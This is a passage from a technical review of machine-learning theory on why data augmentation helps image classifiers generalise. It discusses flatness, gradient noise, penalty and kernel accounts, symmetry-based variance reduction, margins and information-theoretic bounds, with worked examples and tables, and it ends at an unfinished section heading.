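Geiping and colleagues found that putting copies in the same batch reduces noise and flatness, and Fort and colleagues found that it reduces test error. These measurements are compatible, but the explanations conflict. Geiping and colleagues attribute part of augmentation's benefit to the noise it adds and the resulting flatness, while Fort and colleagues conclude that noise from the alterations is harmful and that the benefit comes from the change in the average gradient.

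The second study is stronger evidence on this question because it varied the noise, retuned training each time and measured test accuracy, whereas Geiping and colleagues measured noise and flatness and inferred the link to accuracy. But the 0.2-point difference on CIFAR-100 is so small that the noise may be unimportant rather than harmful.

Fort and colleagues argue that the gradient noise from choosing different images for each batch improves generalisation, and that reducing the noise from augmentation lets training tolerate more of this batch noise. But networks with fewer augmented copies per image did better when training continued far beyond its best length, to 512 passes. Fewer copies means more augmentation noise, so this noise may protect an overtrained network, which could matter when the length of training is fixed in advance.

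Flatness could still contribute without gradient noise. Augmentation changes the average gradient, and therefore the loss that training minimises. The solutions of this augmented loss may be flatter regardless of how training reaches them, a possibility that Geiping and colleagues allow for.

### Is flatness a cause of better generalisation?

An old objection is that flatness depends on how the weights are scaled. Suppose a network multiplies a positive input by w₁ and then by w₂. The weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) compute the same function, but adding 0.01 to w₂ changes the output by 1% in the first case and doubles it in the second, so the second solution looks much sharper. Dinh and colleagues made this argument in 2017 for a common family of flatness measures. The usual reply is to use measures that such rescaling does not affect, which is the purpose of Geiping and colleagues' adjustment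 for filter size.

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, give a theoretical reason to expect augmentation to lead to flat minima. A small change in the weights often has the same effect as a small change in the input. If a model multiplies its input 3 by a weight of 2, raising the weight to 2.1 has the same effect as raising the input to 3.15. A model with low loss on every input near the training examples should therefore also have low loss when its weights change slightly.

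The theorem assumes that augmentation can produce every image within some small distance of the original. Flips and crops do not meet this condition because they produce only a few images, which can differ greatly from the original in their pixel values. The theorem also applies to the least flat of all perfect solutions, which may not be the one that training finds.

In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three methods that produce at least some copies close to the original gave flatter networks on all three measures. Two methods that use another neural network to change an image's style produce almost no close copies, and their results were mixed. But closeness does not explain the differences within the first group. On CIFAR-100, PixMix produced about 80 times fewer close copies than AugMix, yet its networks were flatter on every measure. Yoo and Yoon were mainly interested in damaged images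 and other shifts in the data, rather than ordinary test error.

More recent results are evidence against flatness as the explanation. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) trained ten pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The networks in each pair had the same starting weights, but only one was trained with random rotations and crops. Augmentation raised test accuracy from 72.0% to 88.6%, but it also increased all three measures of sharpness. The two measures designed to withstand rescaling of the weights rose roughly a hundredfold. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method invented to find flat solutions, also raised accuracy while increasing sharpness.

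Mason-Williams and colleagues propose that sharpness reflects how complicated the learned function is. In a simpler experiment, small networks learned to separate two rings of points. When the rings were closer together, the networks learned sharper solutions but still classified every test point correctly. A sharp solution may therefore be necessary for a difficult task rather than a sign of memorisation.

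The increase in sharpness on CIFAR-10 may have another cause. For a two-class network trained with cross-entropy, the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability given to the correct class. This is 0.0001 when p is 99.99% and 0.0099 when p is 99%, so a network can appear about a hundred times sharper just because it is slightly less certain about its training images. The reported gaps imply that training accuracy fell from 100% to about 99% with augmentation, so some loss of certainty is likely.

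The results on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, fit this reading. Augmentation lowered training accuracy from about 99.9% to 70.8% but hardly changed test accuracy (50.3% to 50.8%). The one sharpness measure resistant to rescaling that Mason-Williams and colleagues could compute rose more than fiftyfold. If such measures mostly reflect how closely a network fits its training images, their rise under augmentation is weak evidence that sharpness is beneficial, and the flatness of an unaugmented network is equally weak evidence that it will generalise.

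## Theory: augmentation as a penalty on the model

Noise, flatness and invariance tend to change together in trained networks, so their effects are hard to separate. In simpler models we can calculate what augmentation does. If the model is linear in its weights and the loss is squared error, training on altered copies of the examples amounts to ordinary training with an added penalty. The penalty resembles weight decay, but its form depends on the alterations, and in some cases it leaves the training error at zero.

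### Random noise penalises the slope

The oldest of these results concerns adding small random noise to each input. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) analyses networks that receive fresh noise each time an example is used, which is a form of dynamic augmentation. Earlier experiments had found that such noise could improve generalisation, and the intuition was that it smears out each data point and makes it hard to fit exactly.

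Take one input x with label y, and add noise ξ with mean zero and variance σ². If the noise is small, the model's output is approximately

f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ξ f′(x) + ½ξ² f″(x)

Put this into the squared error and average over the noise. Terms proportional to ξ average to zero, and ξ² averages to σ². Ignoring higher powers of σ, the result is

E[(f(x + ξ) − y)²] ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ² f′(x)² + σ² (f(x) − y) f″(x)

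The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second penalises the squared slope of the function. The third has no lower bound, so minimising this expression directly could fail. Bishop showed that this term is negligible at the minimum. With plenty of data and a flexible network, the best output at x differs from the average label there only by order σ², so the term is of order σ⁴. (Bishop's paper prints it with an extra factor of ½, apparently by mistake, but the conclusion is the same.) For small noise, training on noisy copies therefore gives the same network as training on the originals with a slope penalty, a form of Tikhonov regularisation.

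With cross-entropy, the penalty also depends on how confident the network is. With two classes and a logistic function that turns the network's score a(x) into a probability p, Bishop's penalty is (σ²/2) p(1 − p) a′(x)². As in the sharpness measurements of the previous section, the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the network is nearly certain, so the penalty mainly falls on steep changes in the score where the network is unsure.

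For a linear model with one weight, f(x) = wx, the slope is w everywhere and there is no curvature. The calculation is then exact for noise of any size, and the augmented loss is

(wx − y)² + σ²w²

This is exactly weight decay with α = 2σ². Suppose the only training example has x = 1 and y = 1, and the noise variance is 0.25. Training minimises (w − 1)² + 0.25w², so the weight is 1/1.25 = 0.8 instead of 1. The squared error on the original example rises from 0 to 0.04.

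Now suppose the label 1 stands for one class and −1 for the other, and the sign of the output is the predicted class. An output of 0.8 has the right sign, so the model still makes no mistakes on its training set, even though its training loss has risen. If the noise is normally distributed, about 2.3% of the noisy copies have a negative input, and the models with weights 1 and 0.8 both misclassify them.

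This noise doesn't improve the classifier, because the two sets of weights agree on the class of every input. To change the classification, a penalty has to alter some weights more than others.

### The penalty for other alterations

The same calculation works for any alteration that keeps the label, provided the model is linear in a fixed set of features. Write the model as f(x) = θᵀφ(x), where φ(x) is the list of features and θ the list of weights. Let μᵢ be the average feature vector over all altered copies of example i. Let Λ be the covariance matrix of the copies' features around that average, itself averaged over the training examples. Since the mean square of any random quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, the augmented loss is

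A(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (θᵀμᵢ − yᵢ)² + θᵀΛθ

The first term measures the fit at the average altered features. The second is the variance of the model's output across altered copies of the same example. This equation is exact even for large alterations. Anagnostidis and colleagues used the same identity for random labels, and in both cases only the first term contains the labels.

Independent noise on every feature gives Λ = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix, so the penalty is ordinary weight decay. In the coordinate-swap example near the start, the penalty is (w₁ − w₂)². Morisset and colleagues show that if the alteration also changes the label, the loss gains the term −2θᵀΩ, where Ω is the covariance between the altered features and the altered labels.

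A small example shows how much the choice of alteration matters. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ and the only training example is the input (2, 1) with the label 2. Any weights with 2θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 fit it exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the smallest such weights, (0.8, 0.4). The table gives the results of adding noise with variance 0.25 to one or both coordinates of the input. The test input is (1, 0), whose true value is 1.

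| Noise added to | Weights | Output on training example (label 2) | Output on test input (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither input | (0.80, 0.40) | 2 | 0.80 |
| x₂ only | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| x₁ only | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Both inputs | (0.76, 0.38) | 1.90 | 0.76 |

Adding noise to x₂ leaves the label correct and removes the test error without raising the training error. Adding noise to x₁ should change the label, but the label is kept the same, so the model learns to ignore the input that matters while still fitting the training example perfectly. Adding noise to both inputs is equivalent to weight decay, which shrinks the weights but keeps their ratio.

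### When training error can stay at zero

Neither term of A(θ) can be negative, so the augmented loss is zero only if both terms are zero. This requires the model to fit each training example exactly and give the same output for all its altered copies. In the table, such a fit exists when only one input is noisy. When both inputs are noisy, only θ = 0 gives a constant output, and it doesn't fit the label.

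Augmentation usually raises the squared error on the original examples if no exact fit gives the same output for every altered copy of an example. Suppose the alterations leave the average features unchanged, and an exact fit's output varies between copies. A small change to the weights can lower the penalty on this variation in proportion to the size of the change, while the squared error rises only with the square of that size. A small enough change therefore lowers the augmented loss, so the exact fit does not minimise it.

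If each of n examples appears in k versions, including the original, a linear model with p weights has to satisfy nk equations to fit them all exactly. In general it can do this only if nk is at most p. A linear model of grey images with 784 pixels could fit up to 784 images in general position, but only 392 if it also had to fit their mirror reflections.

This limit also affects test error. In *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022) trained linear models with 128 weights on simulated data. Without augmentation, test error peaked near 128 training examples, where the model has only just enough weights to fit them all. With k fixed versions of each example, the peak moved to about 128/k examples. Adding a few fixed copies can therefore move the peak closer to the size of a given training set. The peak became lower and narrower as k grew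 and almost disappeared beyond k = 8. There was no peak when the model minimised the average loss over all alterations, which training on continual fresh alterations approximates.

### The kernel account

For losses other than squared error, the split into a fit and a penalty is approximate. Dao, Gu and colleagues derived this split for kernel classifiers, which are linear in a fixed set of features, in *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018). They cite Zhang and colleagues for the common view that augmentation is a regulariser, but argue that regularisation is only part of its effect.

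Let Λᵢ be the covariance matrix for the copies of example i. Expanding a smooth convex loss ℓ around the average features gives

A(θ) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ [ ℓ(θᵀμᵢ, yᵢ) + ½ ℓ″(θᵀμᵢ, yᵢ) θᵀΛᵢθ ]

The first part trains the model on averaged features, which vary less under the alterations than the original features do. The second part penalises the variation that remains. For squared error, ℓ″ is 2, and the formula becomes the exact one above. For two-class cross-entropy, ℓ″ is p(1 − p), as in Bishop's result.

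Dao and colleagues tested the approximation on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with rotations, crops and blur. Using both the averaging and the penalty reproduced the effect of real augmentation well. On MNIST, with the penalty alone, the model's test predictions differed from those of a truly augmented model six to nine times as often as with both.

In a separate test of kernel classifiers with rotations of up to 15 degrees, averaging the features gave almost the whole gain from augmentation. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 39.4% without augmentation, 45.3% with ordinary augmentation and 45.2% with averaged features. On MNIST, the figures were 96.1%, 97.6% and 97.6%. The test images were randomly rotated like the altered copies, so the gains would probably have been smaller on upright images.

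A second result in the same paper applies to classifiers flexible enough to learn any function. Suppose a computer keeps generating copies through random sequences of alterations, occasionally starting again from an original image. Under mild conditions, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on ever more of these copies approaches a kernel classifier, which decides the class of a new image by a weighted vote of the training images. A training image has more weight if the alterations can easily turn it into the new image. When the alteration is Gaussian noise, the weight is close to a bell-shaped function of the distance between the two images.

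This helps explain how a flexible model can be trained on altered copies and still fit the originals. With squared error, the best output at any point is the average of the training labels, weighted by how likely each example is to produce that point when altered. The table gives the best output at x = 1 when Gaussian noise is added to two training examples, x = 0 with label −1 and x = 1 with label 1.

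| Standard deviation of the noise | Output at x = 1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.99999 | less than 0.000001 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.57 |

The model's output has the right sign in every row, so it makes no mistakes on the original examples. The loss on them hardly rises until the noise is large enough for copies of differently labelled examples to overlap. This is consistent with Bishop's slope penalty, since a flexible function can be flat around each training input and change steeply in the gaps between them. Bishop assumed a very large dataset, which leaves no such gaps.

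Dao and colleagues also proposed a way to predict, before training a model, whether an alteration will help. They compute the similarities between images from the averaged features and check how closely these match the ideal values, which are 1 for images of the same class and 0 for all others. A closer match was generally associated with higher accuracy, both for kernel classifiers and for LeNet, a small convolutional network. Using this measure on MNIST, they correctly selected rotations and rejected flips.

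### Noise, masking and the spectrum of the data

Lin and colleagues asked when the penalty lowers test error in linear models. If the average altered copy equals the original, the weights that minimise the augmented squared error are

θ = (XᵀX + nΛ)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the training inputs and y is the list of labels. Lin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to two steps. First, divide the data in each direction by the standard deviation that the alterations produce there. Then apply ridge regression, which is linear regression with ordinary weight decay. The second step reduces overfitting to noisy labels. The first changes the data's spectrum, meaning how much the inputs vary in different directions, and can help or hurt.

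Random masking sets each feature to zero with probability β and, in its unbiased version, divides the others by 1 − β so that the average stays the same. The penalty on a feature's squared weight is then β/(1 − β) times the feature's mean square. Cutout behaves much like masking in this theory if the blank area is small. Randomly replacing words in a text is related, but the formula does not carry over directly because words are not numbers.

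Take two uncorrelated features with mean zero, one with variance 100 and the other with variance 1. With many training examples, a feature with variance v and penalty c keeps a share v/(v + c) of its true weight. These are the results for noise with variance 1 and for masking with a probability of 20%:

| | Feature with variance 100 | Feature with variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty from noise | 1 | 1 |
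| Share of weight kept with noise | 99% | 50% |
| Penalty from masking | 25 | 0.25 |
| Share of weight kept with masking | 80% | 80% |

Noise mostly preserves the weight of the high-variance feature. Masking treats both features alike, which helps only if the low-variance feature is important.

The difference matters most when the model has more weights than training examples. Ridge regression can then work well if the useful information lies in a few high-variance directions, because it shrinks those least, but masking removes this advantage.

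Lin and colleagues describe the trade-off as one between bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over the noise in the training labels, and variance is the error that comes from that noise. Stronger masking lowers variance and raises bias. A low masking probability can keep the bias small when there are many more examples than weights. If there are many more weights than examples, their bound on the bias stays large at any masking probability, and the rise in bias can outweigh the fall in variance. They reach a similar conclusion about alterations based on symmetries, although earlier theory had found that averaging over symmetries helps.

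Masking works better when it targets irrelevant features. In a simulation with 128 features, only one of which affected the label, Lin and colleagues masked the irrelevant features 20% of the time and varied how often they masked the useful one. Masking the useful feature less than the others lowered the bias and hardly changed the variance. This agrees with the small example above, where noise on x₂ helped and noise on x₁ hurt. They also introduce an alteration that rotates the input in many randomly chosen planes. In theory, it reduces variance about as much as ridge regression, with about the same bias as an unaugmented model when there are many more weights than examples.

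Very weak augmentation shows most clearly that test error can change while training error barely does. As Gaussian noise shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches the exact fit with the smallest weights, the one gradient descent from zero also finds without augmentation. As the masking probability shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches a different exact fit, in which features with a large mean square have smaller weights. For the training example (2, 1) with the label 2, weak noise gives the weights (0.8, 0.4) and weak masking gives (0.5, 1). Both have almost no training error, but their outputs at (1, 0) are 0.8 and 0.5. Lin and colleagues found the corresponding gap in simulations. A penalty too weak to noticeably change the training fit can therefore still determine which of many exact fits the model learns.

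### Why classification tolerates more than regression

An extreme alteration shows how augmentation can affect regression and classification differently. Suppose augmentation replaces every input x with 2x and keeps its label. A linear model trained on these inputs learns weights half their usual size. On ordinary test inputs, its outputs are half as large as they should be, which is a serious error in regression. In classification, the sign of each output is unchanged, so the model makes the same predictions as it would without augmentation.

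Lin and colleagues make this precise for a problem in which a single feature determines the class. They call the part of the output that comes from this feature "survival" (S) and the typical size of the contribution from all other features "contamination" (C). If the inputs follow a normal distribution, the share of mistakes is

½ − (1/π) arctan(S/C)

The share of mistakes depends only on the ratio of S to C. If we scale the true output to have variance 1, the squared error is (1 − S)² + C², which also depends on the sizes of S and C. Suppose augmentation reduces S from 0.8 to 0.1 and C from 0.8 to 0.01. The share of mistakes falls from 25% to 3.2%, but the squared error rises from 0.68 to 0.81. Strong shrinkage can therefore help a classifier and harm a regression model, provided it shrinks the irrelevant contributions more.

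Simulations with 128 features and 64 training examples fit this pattern. In regression, Gaussian noise needed careful tuning, while masking and random rotation worked about equally well over a wide range of strengths. In classification, all three were fairly insensitive to strength. The theorem for alterations that shift the average input requires the average alteration to preserve the sign of the useful feature and change it independently of the other features. Flipping handwritten digits could easily violate this condition.

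Shrunken outputs may also matter to anyone who reads them as probabilities. Bouyahia and colleagues cite an argument that augmentation can make a model's uncertainty estimates inaccurate, which its error rate would not show.

### A formula for test error

Lin and colleagues mostly prove bounds, which can leave out constant factors. Morisset and colleagues derive a formula for the test error of a network in which only the last layer is trained and the earlier layers are frozen or random. The formula is an approximation that becomes accurate as the numbers of training examples and features grow in proportion. It also applies to alterations that shift the average input.

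In the simplest case, augmentation adds a penalty in the directions in which the copies vary. This case assumes that the features are the right ones for the task and that the alteration changes neither the average features nor the label. Augmentation then lowers test error if most of the variation is in directions that do little to predict the label. If the copies vary mainly in informative directions, the added bias can outweigh the reduction in variance. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' account.

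More surprisingly, augmentation can reduce variance while barely raising bias when a model has the wrong features. In simulations, Morisset and colleagues generated the labels from 700 features of one random network and fitted them using 700 features of another. The inputs had 1,000 values, and the augmentation kept each value with a probability of 20% and replaced the rest with random noise. As the augmented loss made up more of the total training loss, variance fell, but bias stayed about the same over a wide range and rose markedly only at extreme settings. In correctly specified models, by contrast, stronger regularisation steadily raises bias. Morisset and colleagues explain that a model with the wrong features already has a large bias, so the amount augmentation adds can be negligible.

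They found a similar pattern on real images when they predicted a missing square of 25 pixels at the centre of MNIST digits from the other 759. Noise, masking and a combination of the two all beat ridge regression without augmentation when training images were scarce. Most of the gain came from lower variance, with only a limited rise in bias.

Weight decay alone might provide part of that gain, because every MNIST model used the same small ridge penalty, 0.001. The simulations give stronger evidence on this point, since augmentation improved the results at every penalty tested between 0.01 and 1. Both experiments report test error but not training error. The theory is least certain close to interpolation, because halving the ridge penalty multiplies the main term of its error bound by about 23. Morisset and colleagues say that practitioners cannot yet use the formula to predict whether an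 alteration will help, partly because it uses averages over the whole population of data.

### Features that change during training

All the exact results above assume fixed features, so the model can reduce the penalty θᵀΛθ only by shrinking or redirecting its weights θ. A deep network can also learn features that vary less between altered copies, which makes Λ smaller. It may then fit the training data exactly and give the same output for every copy of an example, even when no model with fixed features could. Zhang and colleagues' network presumably did this when it fitted random labels on freshly rotated images.

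Morisset and colleagues defend using random features by citing evidence that random networks can perform about as well as trained ones if their weights share certain statistics with the trained weights. But those statistics come from an already trained network, so the evidence does not explain how augmentation affects feature learning.

The formulas also leave out the path that training takes. Linear regression with a positive penalty in every direction has a single best solution, which the formulas describe. The loss of a deep network can have many minima, and which one training reaches may depend on the learning rate, the batches and the stopping time. The formulas therefore cannot show whether gradient noise, which Geiping and colleagues and Fort and colleagues studied, matters.

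With fixed features, averaging the copies produced nearly all of the gain. But when Dao and colleagues trained LeNet on averaged features, the result was almost the same as training without augmentation, which suggests that the variance penalty matters more when features are learned. The result also depended on where they averaged. Averaging at the first layer could lose nearly all the benefit of rotations, whereas averaging at a later layer kept 92% of the accuracy gain and saved 30% of the computation.

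## Theory: symmetry, sample size and margins

The penalty formulas in the previous section apply to any alteration, including random noise. Theorists can prove more when the altered examples are as likely to occur in the world as the originals. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) shows that in this case, averaging over the alterations removes random variation from what a model learns without adding bias.

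Mirror reflection leaves the distribution of animal photographs roughly unchanged, because a cat faces left about as often as it faces right. Added noise always changes the distribution at least slightly, since the noisy images vary more than the originals. Chen and colleagues mostly study alterations that form a group, such as rotations and reflections, meaning that each one can be undone and any two combine into another. Crops don't form a group, because a crop loses the edge of the picture and can't be undone, but the basic result about variance still holds for them if the distribution of images stays the same.

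### Splitting the variance

Let f(X) be any number computed from a random example X, such as the model's loss on it, and let f̄(X) be the average of f over all altered copies of X. If a copy gX has the same distribution as X, then f(gX) has the same mean as f(X), and so does f̄(X). The variance splits into two parts:

Var f(X) = Var f̄(X) + E[ Var_g f(gX) ]

The first part is the variance between sets of copies, and the second is the average variance within a set. Using f̄ instead of f removes the second part.

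Suppose there are only four possible images, all equally likely: a cat, its reflection, a dog and its reflection. Their losses are 1, 3, 5 and 7, with a mean of 4 and a variance of (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. Averaging the losses on each image and its reflection gives 2 for the cat and 6 for the dog. The mean is still 4, but the variance falls from 5 to 4 because averaging removes the variance within each pair, which is 1.

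Training uses the average loss over n random images to estimate the average over all possible images. In this example, augmentation reduces the variance of that estimate from 5/n to 4/n.

Chen and colleagues apply the same split to the gradient of the loss. For a model of fixed size trained on ever more examples, they derive

Σ_aug = Σ₀ − V⁻¹ E[ Cov_g ∇L(θ₀, gX) ] V⁻¹

Here Σ₀ and Σ_aug are n times the covariance of the learned weights without and with augmentation, θ₀ is the best possible set of weights, and V is the curvature of the expected loss at θ₀. Augmentation helps most when different copies of an image give gradients that point in different directions, and it doesn't help if every copy gives the same gradient.

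One simulation uses a list of 100 noisy measurements whose true values read the same forwards and backwards. Without augmentation, the best estimate of the true values is the list itself. Augmentation changes the best estimate to the average of the list and its reversal, so each entry averages two independent measurements. The mean squared error fell from about 1 to about ½, as the theory predicts.

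A shorter list shows what happens to the training error. Suppose the true values are (3, 5, 5, 3) and the measurements are (4, 5, 3, 3). The unaugmented estimate fits the measurements exactly, and its total squared error against the true values is 1 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 5. The augmented estimate is (3.5, 4, 4, 3.5), and its total squared error is 2.5 against both the true values and the measurements. The estimate improves because it no longer fits the noise, so this example satisfies the weaker reading of the claim but not the stronger one.

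Larger symmetry groups can give larger gains. For a two-layer network whose d inputs can be shifted circularly without changing the label, Chen and colleagues calculate that augmentation improves efficiency by a factor of about d/2. The calculation compares information matrices rather than trained networks, and assumes a squared activation function and far more examples than weights.

The theory does not settle whether it is better to augment the data or to build the symmetry into the model. Both approaches give the same estimate for the reversible list. In other problems, restricting the model can remove more variance, but Chen and colleagues find no simple general rule. Their results therefore don't explain why Geiping and colleagues' ordinary networks, trained with flips, beat the mirror-invariant ones on small datasets.

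### When the symmetry is only approximate

Real symmetries are rarely exact. Suppose two quantities that we treat as equal actually differ by δ, and we estimate each from n measurements with noise variance σ². Averaging the two estimates halves their variance but moves each expected value by δ/2. The mean squared error changes from σ²/n to σ²/(2n) + δ²/4. For σ = 1 and δ = 0.2:

| Measurements of each quantity | Error without averaging | Error with averaging |
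|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.0125 |

More data reduces the variance but not the bias from a slightly wrong symmetry, so assuming that symmetry helps on small training sets and hurts on large ones. The general formula in Chen and colleagues' paper behaves the same way. This pattern fits Geiping and colleagues' finding that TrivialAugment's distortions helped much less on larger training sets.

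Chen and colleagues also extend the argument to wide two-layer networks trained by gradient descent. They bound the error rate on new data by the sum of an optimisation error, a complexity term and a bias term. The bias term is half the distance between the original and altered distributions, multiplied by a factor of at least √(md) for m hidden units and d inputs. With 10,000 hidden units and 784 inputs, the factor is at least 2,800. The bound can then be below 1 only if the two distributions are within about 0.0007 of each other, on a scale where each input has length 1. It is therefore unlikely to be informative for realistic alterations.

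The complexity term probably does not explain the narrower generalisation gap. Averaging over augmented copies can only lower the Rademacher complexity of the losses. But Zhang and colleagues' network fitted random labels almost perfectly even on altered images, so its complexity probably stays near the maximum, where the bound is vacuous.

### Why copies do not count as new images

As Hernández-García and König admit, altered copies are not independent examples, so n images with k copies each do not count as nk images in standard generalisation theorems.

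The variance split shows how much the copies are worth for estimating an average. Let B be the variance between sets of copies and C the variance within them. With k randomly drawn copies of each image, the average loss has variance (B + C/k)/n. An average over N independent images has variance (B + C)/N. The two are equal when

N = nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ = B/(B + C)

The number ρ is the correlation between the losses on two copies of the same image. The copies count as nk independent images only if ρ is zero, and as n if ρ is one. In the cat and dog example ρ is 0.8, so ten copies of each of 1,000 images count as about 1,220 independent images instead of 10,000. Adding more copies can never raise this above n/ρ, which is 1,250 here.

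This effective sample size measures how precisely we know an average loss, while Geiping and colleagues' exchange rates compare test accuracies. The two numbers can differ because a small change in the estimated loss can greatly change the solution a flexible model learns.

### How many copies it takes to learn an alteration

Balestriero, Misra and LeCun (2022), in *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples*, measured how many sampled copies are needed to estimate the augmented loss accurately. They found exact formulas for the average and covariance of an image's altered copies. For example, the average over random shifts is a blurred version of the original. For a linear model with squared error, the average and covariance determine the exact augmented loss. They compared this exact loss with estimates from sampled copies.

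For a single 64 by 64 pixel image under random shifts, an accurate estimate of the mean loss took between 1,000 and 10,000 copies. Numbers this large are normal for random sampling, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. If the losses have a standard deviation equal to their mean, 100 copies give an error of about 10%, and 10,000 copies give an error of about 1%.

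Augmented copies of one image can partly substitute for copies of another. Even with thousands of MNIST images, though, Balestriero and colleagues needed at least 50 copies of each to estimate the exact loss accurately. On small training sets, training with 50 copies per image still gave worse test results than training with the exact loss.

The thousand samples in the paper's title are altered copies of existing photographs. In Geiping and colleagues' experiments, four fixed copies per image were enough for a large gain, so augmentation does not need 50 copies to be useful.

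### Which copies add information

The number of copies matters less if they all give the model the same information. Linear regression with more weights than examples makes this precise. As in the worked example near the start, gradient descent from zero can only produce weights in the span of the training inputs, meaning linear combinations of them. If the labels follow a linear rule exactly, the model learns only the part of the true weights that lies in this span.

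In that example, the swapped copy (0, 2) lies outside the span of the only training input, (2, 0), and supplies the missing part. Doubling the input and its label would give (4, 0) with the label 4. The model already predicts that label correctly, so the doubled copy would add nothing.

Mixup adds nothing in this setting either. A linear model that fits two examples exactly also fits every blend of them, provided their labels are blended in the same proportion. If Mixup helps a linear model, it must do so in some other way, such as by reducing the effect of noisy labels.

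Balestriero and colleagues examined copies made by applying common alterations to an image with 38,988 pixel values. The copies varied in only a small number of directions, even when the alterations were strong. That number grew in proportion to the strength of the alteration.

### Margins

A classifier's decision boundary separates the inputs it assigns to different classes. The classifier's margin is the distance from this boundary to the nearest training example. If the margin is wide, small changes to the training examples cannot change their predicted classes. Theorists often use the margin's width as a rough indicator of how well a classifier will generalise.

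Zero training error does not guarantee a wide margin. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with one example at −1 and one from the other class at 1. Every boundary from −1 to 1 separates them, if we count a point on the boundary as correctly classified. The margin shrinks from 1 to 0 as the boundary moves from 0 to 1. If we add altered copies of the examples at −0.5 and 0.5, a boundary that classifies the copies correctly must lie between those values, so its margin on the original examples is at least 0.5. The training error on the original examples is zero with or without the copies.

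Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) showed in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?* that, with d input numbers, it takes at least d + 1 augmented copies to guarantee a positive margin for every linear boundary that makes no training errors. That minimum is two in the example above and 785 for an MNIST digit. If chosen perfectly, d + 1 copies are also enough to guarantee the widest possible margin, but choosing them requires already knowing the best boundary.

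Ordinary augmentation changes each example by a limited amount, which can make a positive margin harder to guarantee. Rajput and colleagues construct datasets in which one class lies along a parabola. If any example in that class has no augmented copy near it, a boundary can touch the parabola at that example and still separate the classes, leaving a margin of zero. Guaranteeing a positive margin therefore requires at least as many augmented copies as there are examples in the class.

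Random noise is inefficient in high dimensions because most of it runs parallel to the boundary. Suppose each copy adds noise of length r in a random direction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the guaranteed margin after adding N copies in total is no more than

r √( (2 ln N + 2 ln(1/δ)) / d )

For 784 inputs, a million copies and δ = 0.01, this limit is 22% of the noise length. Raising it to the full noise length would take about 10¹⁶⁸ copies.

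Longer noise avoids this problem up to a point. In the same setting, noise about five times as long as the widest possible margin almost certainly leaves the classes separable. Rajput and colleagues prove that with noise of a well-chosen length, polynomially many copies can force a margin equal to a fixed fraction of the widest possible. If the noise is too long, no linear boundary can classify all the copies correctly. For two examples with 784 inputs, this almost certainly happens when the noise is more than about 420 times the widest margin and one example has at least 12,544 copies.

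These guarantees cover the worst boundary that fits the data, which is usually not the one that training finds. They also use distance in the input space, where shifting a picture by a few pixels can be a large change. Rajput and colleagues extend the analysis to some nonlinear classifiers, including nearest-neighbour methods, but they study margins, not test error. Their results show that augmentation can rule out some poor solutions with zero training error, but not how much this improves accuracy.

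### An information-theoretic bound

The February 2026 paper by Bouyahia and colleagues bounds the generalisation gap itself, in the version that subtracts the loss on the altered training copies. For n examples with k sampled alterations, their first theorem states that

|expected gap| ≤ R [ √(2 D(P‖P_aug)) + √((2/n) I(S; w)) + (1/n) Σᵢ E √((2/k) Iᵢ(T; w)) ]

The constant R depends on how widely the loss varies, and is ½ when the loss is simply right or wrong. The three terms measure different things:

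- D(P‖P_aug) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original data distribution P and the augmented distribution P_aug. It is zero if they are identical and grows as original-looking examples become rarer among the altered ones.
- I(S; w) is the mutual information between the training set S and the learned weights w, or how much the weights reveal about the training examples.
- Iᵢ(T; w) is how much the weights reveal about the particular alterations T that were drawn, with example i held fixed.

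Stronger augmentation tends to raise the first term and can lower the second. The third term falls as the number of copies grows and becomes zero if training uses every possible alteration. A second theorem replaces the information about the whole training set with separate terms for each example and alteration.

The bound implies an improvement only if its value for the augmented network is smaller than the gap without augmentation. That gap was 14.25 points for Zhang and colleagues' small Inception, so the divergence would have to be below 0.041 even if the other two terms were zero.

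Some useful alterations are far above that. Suppose training turns each photograph upside down half the time. Upright photographs become about half as common, so the divergence is close to ln 2, or 0.69. The first term alone then allows a gap of 59 percentage points. Yet in Geiping and colleagues' experiments, upside-down flips slightly improved accuracy. The bound grows with any change in the distribution, even one that does the model no harm.

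The second term is hard to calculate for a large network. Bouyahia and colleagues give a simpler version that replaces I(S; w) with the logarithm of the number of possible models. The small Inception has about 1.6 million weights. If each is a 32-bit number, this term is about 19, whereas an error rate cannot exceed 1. The true mutual information may be much smaller, but it would have to be estimated.

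Bouyahia and colleagues estimated the terms of the bound for small convolutional networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. They made ten altered copies of each image by rotating and shifting it, and increased the strength of these alterations. They report that the bound closely followed the measured gap. But the bound rose steadily with augmentation strength, mainly because the divergence grew, while the information terms stayed fairly stable. The bound therefore reflected the harm from stronger augmentation but did not predict a benefit.

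Estimating mutual information from below also weakens the guarantee, because the calculated total may be smaller than the true bound. The theorem helps separate the possible effects of augmentation, but its bound is too loose to predict the gains measured in image classifiers.

### What the results assume about training error

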